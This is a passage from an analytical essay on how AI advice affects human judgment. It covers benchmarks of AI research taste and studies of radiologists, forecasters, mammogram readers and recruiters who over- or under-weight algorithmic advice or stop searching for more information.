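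The comparison puts the editors at a disadvantage. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, so the "majority" was very small. Gong and colleagues also removed each paper's methods and results, so the editors had to guess decisions that journals had made with more information. A journal's tier also isn't the same as the quality of an idea, and a model could do well by learning which topics top journals publish. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes similar training on about 720,000 pairs of papers, using citations as the measure, but citations partly reflect where a paper appeared and who wrote it.

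Still, the models learned something about editors' choices that instructions alone had not given the general-purpose models. The models that Gong and colleagues trained to reason in words before answering did worse than those trained to name the tier directly. This resembles the jam experiment, although a model's written reasoning may have little in common with a student's introspection.

### Judging research proposals

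*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, and found that human judges did better than the models. The answers can't be checked quickly. The researchers had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten people with between six months and four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

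Before discussion, when an expert preferred one proposal to another, experts from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that people felt strongly confident about, but stayed near chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues then kept only the cases where a confident expert had scored two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other experts would agree 77% of the time.

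The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Two of the models near chance, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents, so progress on those tests doesn't seem to have carried over to this kind of judgment.

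Some of the experts' disagreements had ordinary causes that they could put into words, so this isn't clear support for Polanyi. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 9% to not knowing about earlier work, and 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Talking about their judgments seems to have helped the confident experts, whereas talking about the robber's face had hurt the witnesses. However, the experts could agree and still be wrong, and nobody has carried out all these proposals to see which ones succeed.

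TASTE also doesn't test the reply properly. Baig and colleagues gave some models examples of the experts' preferences to read before answering, which helped some of them but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked. Gong and colleagues trained their models on thousands of examples. TASTE's ten experts and 135 proposals may not provide enough data to find out whether training would work here.

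Results on other parts of research are mixed. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beats an expert baseline at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that the models could identify the directions a field was taking but seldom the concrete approaches. These results suggest that "taste" is several skills, and that models have picked up some of them without anyone writing down the rules.

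### No words or no trace

Polanyi's critics and defenders often mean different things by knowledge that a machine can't have. It may be knowledge that a person can't state, or knowledge that leaves no trace in any data, and these don't always go together:

| | Leaves a trace in data | Leaves no trace in data |
|---|---|---|
| The person can state it | A patient takes blood thinners, and a nurse enters this on the chart | A caller mentions a visiting relative, and nobody types it in |
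| The person can't state it | A radiologist sees that something is wrong with an X-ray | A screener hears something odd in a voice on an unrecorded line |

Machine learning has made great progress with judgments that people can't explain but that leave recorded data. A radiologist may not be able to explain what looks wrong in an image, but the image is on file, and the eventual diagnosis often is too. People can also record their judgments without meaning to, as when nurses check more often on a patient who worries them.

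More examples don't help with the right-hand column. Suppose that a screener judges risk by some function f(X, V), where X is on record and V is the caller's tone. A model that learns to imitate her from the records alone can at best learn her average judgment for each value of X:

E[f(X, V) | X]

Suppose 100 calls have identical records, but the screener would rate the 50 frightened callers at 18 and the 50 calm ones at 6. The model will learn to rate them all at 12, which is wrong for every caller, and a million more such calls would only reinforce that estimate. The model can't learn what the screener knows because the records lack the sound of the calls, not because they lack words. If the county recorded the audio, a model might learn to detect what the screener hears.

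Even then, copying the screener would copy her mistakes, which the county couldn't easily find because of selective labels. Prussia's foresters had a similar problem because they would have needed results from a second generation of spruce, which nobody had planted yet. Recording can also change what is recorded. A caller who learns that software will analyze their voice may choose their words more carefully, or hang up.

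## Does advice make people underweight what only they know?

A screener can act on an odd tone of voice that the data don't record, but whether she does may depend on how much weight she gives it after seeing a score of 4. People who think partial measurement distorts judgment expect her to underweight the voice, while people who prefer formulas expect her to trust her own impressions and underweight the score. Experiments have found both mistakes, and one person can make both in a single answer.

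### Mixing in a fixed proportion

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) suggests that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions every time, whether or not they know something useful about the case. The researchers call this habit "naïve advice weighting".

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 folding chairs next week. The manager knows that a music festival is coming to town, which will add 30 sales, so the best prediction is 130. But she reads sales records less well than the algorithm and would have predicted 90 from them alone. She adds 30 for the festival and predicts 120. If she then averages her prediction with the algorithm's, she orders 110 chairs.

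Let A be the algorithm's prediction, v the adjustment that her private information justifies, and e her error in reading the records. If w is her weight on advice, then:

her own prediction = A + e + v

her final prediction = A + (1 − w)(e + v)

best prediction = A + v

her final error = (1 − w)e − wv

A higher w removes more of her error, but also more of what she knows about the festival. With w at 0.5, her error shrinks from −10 to −5, but the +30 for the festival also shrinks to +15, a loss of 15 chairs. She ends up 20 chairs short, when she would have been only 10 short without the algorithm. This is crowding out in the strict sense, because she counted the festival in full before she saw the algorithm's figure and gave it half the weight afterwards.

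In a week with no festival, the same habit leads to the opposite mistake:

| | Her own prediction | Algorithm | Even mix | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 120 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| No festival | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Now she relies too little on the algorithm, since she has nothing to add and should accept 100. In the festival week, both predictions were below 130, so no average of them could have been right. She needed to add 30 to the algorithm's figure.

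She may never notice the problem, because averaging works reasonably well over many products. Suppose she always misreads the records by 10, up or down, and for one product in five she knows something that should change the prediction by 30, up or down. Her own predictions have an average squared error of 100, and the algorithm's have 180. The best fixed mix, with a weight of about 0.36 on advice, reduces this to 64. That is better than either alone, so she has good reason to think the method works. But if she had added her private information to the algorithm's figure, the error in this simplified example would have been zero.

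In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. The participants leaned toward a fixed mix, and this raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and too loosely when it wasn't. (In two later experiments, the researchers found ways to reduce the error.)

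A study that reports only the average weight on advice could miss this. If people rely on the algorithm too much for half the products and too little for the other half, the average may look about right. A manager who then tells staff to trust the algorithm less, or more, would fix one kind of mistake but make the other worse.

The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their reliance too little from case to case. It is weaker evidence about people who have used a tool for years. A merchant who has seen the software miss three festivals in a row may have learned to add the festival's expected effect to the forecast instead of averaging the forecast with their own estimate.

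### Better individuals and weaker groups

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not. They combined a mathematical model with image-classification experiments, then used the experimental data to simulate groups. AI advice made each person's answers more accurate, but it also made people's answers more alike and reduced each person's unique knowledge. In the simulations, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

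It may seem odd that everyone can improve while the group gets worse. An invented example shows how. Nine people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about pictures. An AI is right on 80 of them. Alone, each person is right on 58 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong, and they make their mistakes independently of one another. With advice, they nearly always accept the AI's answer:

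| Correct answers | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on the 80 the AI gets right | 58 | 78 |
| One person, on the 20 the AI gets wrong | 12 | 4 |
| One person, in total | 70 | 82 |
| Majority vote of all nine, in total | about 89 | about 80 |

With advice, each person gets 12 more answers right overall but eight fewer right on the questions where only a human could have helped. Without advice, six in ten people correctly answer each question the AI gets wrong, so the majority is usually right too. With advice, only two in ten do, so the majority is almost never right on these questions and the vote mostly repeats the AI's answer.

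For someone deciding alone, such as a lone screener with a good score, only the first three rows matter, and the advice was clearly worth having. The last row matters wherever an organization relies on several people to catch each other's mistakes. A supervisor who has seen the same score as the screener is a weaker check on the screener's recommendation than one who hasn't, and the supervisor and screener may agree more often while catching fewer errors.

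The unique knowledge in this task also differs from a screener's. Everyone looks at the same picture as the AI, so a person who is right when the AI is wrong has usually read the recorded data better. The manager who knows about the festival has information that isn't in the data. A person might easily give up a doubtful reading of a photograph but still hold on to a fact like the festival. The results are therefore better evidence that advice makes people think alike than that it makes them ignore unrecorded factors.

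Fügener and colleagues also tested remedies. One was to personalize the advice so that people didn't all receive the same answer, and this worked well for both individuals and simulated groups.

### Radiologists who kept to their own view

Professionals can make nearly the opposite mistake and give the AI too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

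The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories, which only the radiologist had. A patient's history can matter a great deal to the diagnosis. For example, a pale patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

Most of the radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each of the four experimental conditions. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each experimental condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. A third group of 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare how the same person judged the same X-ray with and without advice. Radiologists gave a probability for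 each medical condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues scored these answers against the combined verdict of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their assessments about 18% of the way toward them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, which was the standard for accuracy. The specialists had read the histories too, so some of that gain may come from having the same information.

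The four conditions also test crowding out fairly directly. If the AI had led radiologists to neglect the history, the history should have helped them less when the AI's prediction was on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable difference. This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one, since a 4% gain could shrink by a third undetected. Some of the doctors' notes also contained no clinical information, so the average mixes patients whose history mattered with others whose history was nearly blank.

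To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. They worked with odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. An ideal radiologist would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own view (d = 1) if the two were independent. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own view almost full weight.

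A radiologist might put the chance of disease at 20%, then see an AI prediction that is eight times more likely if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. If the prediction reflects something she missed, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, she reaches only about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's prediction "automation neglect".

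But the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same image. Suppose the AI is responding only to a faint shadow that she has already taken into account. Its prediction gives her no new information, so she should stay at 20%. The best-fitting version of the model implies that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of theirs even when it isn't, so she goes to 34% here as well. The same step is much too small in one case and too large in the other, just as the shop manager's even mix was.

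These errors explain why the advice did nothing on average. The researchers estimated how each assessment should have changed, and divided the assessments into three groups:

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way, without going too far | 24.7% | 0.111 closer |
| She moves the right way but may go too far | 53.8% | 0.033 further away |
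| She moves the wrong way | 21.5% | 0.043 further away |

The gains and losses canceled almost exactly when weighted by how common they were. The harm was greatest where the AI's prediction was uncertain, or where the radiologist had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

Unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain these results. The instructions said that the AI used only the X-ray, and the radiologists saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test before they began. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference. The estimates are less secure than the main results because this part of the analysis wasn't preregistered. Two other versions of the model gave estimates of 0.23 and 0.49 for b, and close to 1 for d. In all three versions, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but the size of the shortfall varied.

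### Let one of them decide

Because radiologists combined the two sources so badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital should have them do it at all. They imagined a system that uses the AI's prediction for one condition to decide whether the X-ray goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. Radiologists cost about $10 per patient, and the AI's advice didn't reduce that cost, since they took about 4% longer with it.

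The best arrangement depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Below about $100 per missed case, the AI should decide nearly everything. As the cost rises, radiologists should handle up to half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Ideal radiologists would add much more value. If a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and ideal radiologists would decide the rest with its help.

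Dividing the cases this way partly protects private information, because a radiologist who never sees the AI's prediction can't be swayed by it. But the hospital gives up the clinical history for every patient the AI handles alone. If the AI is confident that an X-ray is clear, nobody reads the note saying that the patient has been coughing blood. The calculation treats this loss as acceptable because such cases do less harm, on average, than the mistakes radiologists would make. The risk from broken-leg cases depends on how rare they are among the X-rays the AI classifies with high confidence.

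The arrangement is also based on how radiologists behaved in this experiment, where they used a 2019 AI without long practice. If training could teach them to tell new evidence from old, many more cases should go to a radiologist and the AI together.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, isolates the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent, which economists call "correlation neglect". One example shows why independent evidence is valuable. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's judgment is unknown, the chance of disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

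If the AI and the doctor in the example instead always reacted to the same spot on the same scan, the AI's flag would add no information, and the chance that the patient is ill would still be 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83.1% and may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

Amin and colleagues measure the problem by the overlap, λ, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose that a doctor has clues 1, 2 and 3, that an AI has clues 2, 3 and 4, and that all four are equally reliable. The overlap is two-thirds. The best estimate gives each clue a quarter of the weight. A doctor who averages her own estimate with the AI's does something else:

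| | Clue 1 (only the doctor has it) | Clues 2 and 3 (both have them) | Clue 4 (only the AI has it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1/3 | 1/3 each | 0 |
| Average of doctor and AI | 1/6 | 1/3 each | 1/6 |
| Best combination | 1/4 | 1/4 each | 1/4 |

Clue 1, which only the doctor knows, should lose some weight when a fourth clue arrives, but it loses twice as much as it should. This happens because she gives her own judgment and the AI's equal weight, which seems fair but counts the shared clues twice. She doesn't have to defer to the AI or doubt herself for this to happen. Clue 4, which only the AI contributes, is underweighted just as much.

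In this small example the average is still better than the doctor's estimate alone. Whether that holds in general depends on how good the AI is. In the model, each source has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's, τ_A the AI's, and T the sum of all three. The average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

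AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person who double counts = 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T²

The last term is the cost of the overlap. It disappears if λ is 0, since the person is then right to treat the AI as independent. With an overlap of two-thirds, and with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, the formulas give:

| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with AI, double counting | AI alone | Person with AI, combining correctly |
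|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

In the first row, the AI is weak, and someone who combined the evidence correctly would cut the error by only 0.009. Double counting adds 0.020 to the error, so the person does worse with the advice than without it. In the second row, the AI is as good as the person, and the two together beat either one alone, even with double counting. In the third, the AI is good enough that it does better alone than with a person who double counts.

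When the overlap is below one-half, advice always helps, however weak the AI, because it brings more new evidence than old. Above one-half, advice helps only once the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Above a higher threshold (three-quarters, with the values in the table), the pair is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than they are, and then the AI should decide alone.

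A more powerful AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what a person knows. Amin and colleagues argue that if a new version draws more clues from the same pool, the proportion that the person already knows stays about the same. That proportion changes when the pool changes. If Allegheny's model began to use the sound of calls, it would have some of the information that only the screener had before, and a screener who kept adding her impression of the voice to the score would start to count it twice.

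In the theory, people give the AI's evidence its full stated strength, and their only mistake is treating it as new when it repeats what they already know. The radiologists in the experiment also made this mistake, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its stated strength. The two mistakes partly offset each other, because giving repeated evidence too little weight does less damage than trusting it fully. Teaching radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them to recognize when it repeats what they already know, could therefore make their diagnoses worse.

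### What the weights include

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the same answer can give too little weight both to the AI and to what only the person knows. The manager who orders 110 chairs should have fully accepted the algorithm's reading of the sales records and kept her full adjustment for the festival, but she applied only half of each. A researcher who measured only her weight on advice would get 0.5 and couldn't tell which mistake affected her order more.

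The radiologists' 0.87 is similarly broad. It covers everything they believed before they saw the AI's prediction, including their reading of the X-ray, which the AI could often do better, and the patient's history, which the AI couldn't read. They may have held on to both about equally. If so, they lost little of their private information mainly because they gave the AI's prediction little weight, which is also why they gained little from it. People who defer more readily would correct more of their mistakes but also lose more of their own knowledge.

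That fits the three experiments, but none of them tested it. The studies also differ in who took part and what they knew. The forecasters were recruited online for an unfamiliar task, while the radiologists had trained for years to read such images and may have been overconfident. Either difference could explain some of the disagreement.

An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the radiology design with histories chosen in advance, some decisive and others uninformative, for patients with diagnoses confirmed by later tests. Researchers would then estimate three weights instead of two, for the radiologist's reading of the image, the history and the AI's prediction. If experts also combine their own judgment with the AI's prediction in fixed proportions, seeing the prediction should reduce their accuracy most for patients with decisive histories, though the loss might not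 show up in an average over all patients. If they add the history to the AI's prediction, decisive histories should influence their diagnoses as much with the AI as without it.

Even in this design, the radiologists would receive the history. A screener often has to ask for the detail that matters, and she can't weigh it if she doesn't ask.

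## Does advice make people stop looking for more?

Even a conscientious person who reasons perfectly may stop looking for more information too soon, at least from the patient's point of view. So when a low score persuades a screener not to call someone back, or a doctor not to order a test, laziness is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one.

### A doctor who stops testing

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice, updates her beliefs correctly, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. Finding out more takes effort, which the model measures by how much uncertainty it removes:

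cost of a test = uncertainty before it − average uncertainty after it

She chooses the tests that most improve her decisions, after accounting for the effort they take. Chen and colleagues judge her only by her decisions, because organizations often can't see how much effort someone made.

In their main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the illness is severe, in which case treatment is worth 3 points, and a 30% chance that it is mild, in which case treatment is worth 1. In the other 60% of cases, the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful, so treatment is worth −3. Not treating is always worth 0.

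Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 points per patient on average. An AI then tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the illness is severe. She treats every severe patient, stops testing the others and leaves them untreated. Her decisions are now worth only 0.300. Working through the model's formulas shows where the loss comes from:

| Patients, out of 1,000 | Value of treating each one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
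|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| 300 mild | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 harmed by treatment | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total value | | 364 | 300 |

The AI helps 14 additional severe patients and spares nine people a harmful treatment, but 133 mild patients lose a treatment that would have done them some good. The doctor used to test mainly to find severe cases, and those tests also found many of the mild ones. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, a test that perfectly told the remaining patients apart would add only 0.33 points of benefit per patient, while doing the test would subtract 0.64. Less thorough tests would also subtract more than they add.

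The doctor is better off. Without AI, the effort of testing took away 0.244 points per patient and left her with 0.120. With AI, she keeps the full 0.300. Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the effort of testing and what else they could do with the time. A clinic that uses the saved hours to see more patients may do more good overall. If the doctor just goes home earlier, the mild patients are worse off for her benefit.

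A better AI wouldn't necessarily fix this. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice can do this kind of harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better. Decisions suffer when the advice is informative enough that people stop searching, but doesn't make up for what they would have found. In the example, an AI that identified all three conditions would raise the value to 0.600, because the doctor would have nothing left to look for.

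### Why two possibilities are safer

In this model, advice can't make decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as a child being in danger or not. Suppose a screener keeps investigating until she thinks the chance of danger is below 10% or above 80%. Under the model's assumptions, those thresholds are the same wherever she starts. If a score leaves her between them, she carries on until she reaches one. If it takes her past one, she stops, but she is already surer than her own investigation would have made her.

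When there are three possibilities, advice can answer one of a doctor's questions and remove her reason for investigating another. The doctor learned for certain that a patient's illness wasn't severe, but she still didn't know whether it was mild.

This protection depends on the model's assumption that the surer someone already is, the less effort it takes to settle the matter completely. But calling someone back takes ten minutes whatever the screener believes. Suppose a call always reveals the truth, and she makes one only if her chance of being wrong without it is above 10%. With no score, she thinks danger is as likely as not, so she calls every time and is always right. If an accurate score moves her estimate of the chance of danger to either 5% or 95%, she stops calling and is wrong in one case out of 20. Her decisions get worse even though there are only two possibilities, danger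 or no danger, so the result offers little reassurance when getting the next piece of information takes a fixed amount of time.

Advice can also redirect a search without ending it. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, someone sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one. A correct answer is worth 30 points for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. Each serious category has a 12.7% chance of being correct, and the routine one has a 62% chance. Guessing a serious category is worth 3.8 points on average and guessing routine is worth 3.1, so she concentrates on telling the serious ones apart. This raises the value of her decisions to 4.59 points.

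Four times out of five, the AI's advice raises the chance of "routine" to 70%. Routine is now the best guess, and she pays less attention to the differences between the serious categories. If she did no checking of her own, the advice would improve her decisions from 3.8 to 4.2. But her checking now adds only 0.37 instead of 0.79, so she ends up at 4.57, slightly worse than without the advice. The loss is under 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't occur if every category matters equally or if there are only three categories.

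The model assumes an unusually capable person who knows exactly how reliable the AI is and how likely each condition was beforehand, and who can gather as much or as little information as she chooses. It therefore shows that a search can end too early without any bias or carelessness, but it can't show how often this happens. It also can't represent a screener who never thinks to ask about a visiting relative, because the person in the model starts with a complete list of possibilities.

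### Gauges that nobody checked

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick while watching for other events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

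Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed only 0.18. Skitka calls these "omission errors", meaning that people overlook a problem because the software didn't detect it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed them 3.92 times on average even though the gauges or map showed otherwise. Skitka's averages imply this breakdown:

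| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where it gave wrong instructions | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid was worth having overall, although it made students much worse at the events it got wrong. Students with the aid were no better at the joystick task, so they don't seem to have checked less in order to concentrate on that task, which could have been a sensible use of limited attention. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can apparently estimate that a system misses about one event in five and still not check for the ones it misses.

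In a second experiment, neither adding a co-pilot nor telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made a detectable difference to omission errors. The co-pilots were not just observing, as they also had multiplication problems to do.

These experiments are dated as evidence about AI. The aid was closer to an alarm than to a system that gives reasons, and the participants were students taking part for course credit. The gauges were in plain view, whereas a screener has to make a phone call. The experiments are still useful mainly because they compare the same events with and without the aid, which a test for crowding out requires.

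### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Researchers made a similar comparison with professionals trained to read mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers examined 60 cases with the output of software that marks suspicious areas, and another 19 examined the same cases without it. When the software left a cancer completely unmarked, readers who had its output recalled the patient for more tests 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without it. These figures exclude six cancers that were probably invisible.

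The two groups weren't randomized, because Alberdi and colleagues added the second only after the first had done surprisingly badly. They had also chosen cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. They didn't warn the readers, who knew from an earlier trial that the software usually caught most cancers. In ordinary use, it marked so many harmless spots that a mammogram with no marks really was reassuring. The experiment shows what happens when that reassurance is wrong, but it was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic.

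It also doesn't show whether readers stopped searching or saw something odd and decided it must be harmless because the software hadn't marked it. This section covers only the first case. In the second, readers gave what they saw too little weight, as the shop manager did with the festival.

Eye-tracking can help separate the two. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening program as they read 60 cases. Six weeks later, the readers saw the same cases with a current AI product. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

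A 6% drop in that rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, though it doesn't show where the readers were looking. Some of them probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, they correctly cleared her 39% of the time in the second round, up from 21%. Since every reader used the AI in that round, the design can't separate the AI's influence from a general shift toward fewer recalls.

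Searching less can also go along with better results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' eyes settled on less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their score for telling cancers from healthy tissue rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

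Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and for most patients it evidently was. But people could have done worse on the few cancers that the AI doesn't mark without it showing in an average over 150 women. Taib and colleagues deliberately made such cases common. The results are compatible if AI draws people's eyes to a smaller area that usually contains the cancer.

Some of this may come from the display rather than from trust in the software. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that marks drawn on a mammogram capture attention and cover some of the tissue. They instead tested a written message beside the image. A hotline score is more like the written message, since it doesn't point to any particular part of a call.

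All of these readers were searching an image that the software had also analyzed, so the experiments show how advice affects the search through recorded data. They provide weaker evidence about whether a doctor with an AI result still asks the patient about having felt a lump.

### Recruiters with a better algorithm

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications. They had to pick out applicants with good math skills. Dell'Acqua could check their choices because the applications used data from real people who had taken a math test. Recruiters had to click buttons to see most of each application, so he counted clicks to measure how much they looked at.

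Some recruiters worked alone, others had an algorithm that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, and a fourth group had perfect predictions as a benchmark. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was. Those with the 75% algorithm spent more time and effort on the applications than those with the 85% one, and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Dell'Acqua also found that they made more accurate assessments, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters.

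Dell'Acqua had predicted this with a model in which checking an applicant takes the same effort whatever the recruiter believes, like the screener's ten-minute call. The recruiter checks everyone if the algorithm is useless and doesn't need to check anyone if it is perfect. If the algorithm is somewhere in between, the recruiter is tempted to skip some checks that would have changed the decision.

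The fall in effort is more convincing than the fall in accuracy. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the recruiters' accuracy from Dell'Acqua's regression results:

| Recruiter's help | Algorithm alone | Recruiter's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker algorithm | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger algorithm | 85% | 74.4% |

On simple yes-or-no decisions, the two groups with algorithms did about equally well. The difference was clearer on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached statistical significance. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions told one group that the algorithm had performed "very well" and the other that it had performed "well". Collins doubts that a new experiment would find the difference in accuracy again, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

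Given the table, "falling asleep" is also an odd description of what went wrong. A recruiter who never opened an application and always accepted the stronger algorithm's answer would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters lost about 11 percentage points by overruling it without searching enough to improve on its answers. They often looked at less of the application than their colleagues did. Searching more would have helped only if the applications contained useful information that the algorithm hadn't used, and nothing in the results suggests that they did.

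### Fact-checkers with a search link

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. For each statement, participants saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true, beside a link to a Google search on its subject. The researchers recorded whether participants clicked the link and how long they took, and asked whether they had used any outside source.

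Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of the information they found themselves. For the statements people had to judge, accuracy was highest when they saw the AI's full estimate, so hiding it to keep them working would not have helped. The researchers note that this contrasts with Dell'Acqua's result.

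Their method is close to a direct test of Chen and colleagues' theory. They estimated V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI puts its chance of being true at x. In both papers, more informative advice always helps on average if the curve linking belief to decision quality is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If people stopped searching too early, accuracy would dip at fairly confident predictions, which could make the curve non-convex. The estimated curve was roughly convex. Chen and colleagues also expect no harm in this case, because there are only two possibilities: the statement is true or it is false.

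The result may depend on the kind of search available. Anyone can look up a public fact, and the AI may already have learned it. But a screener who calls a neighbor can learn something no model has seen, so skipping that call could do more harm than skipping a search for a public fact. The result may also depend on the model. The AI in the study was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would do only negligibly better at this task than the AI alone. People's own searches would add almost nothing to the judgments in that case, so the effort saved by skipping them would be a clear gain.

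People usually start looking for more information when they realize they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became less willing to admit ignorance after seeing AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. Money helped somewhat. People who could earn it more often declined to answer and asked for the AI's advice much less. The experiments didn't measure whether people searched for more information, so we can only infer that advice makes them search less, since a person who already has an answer has less reason to look for one.

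### Patients who don't know what to mention

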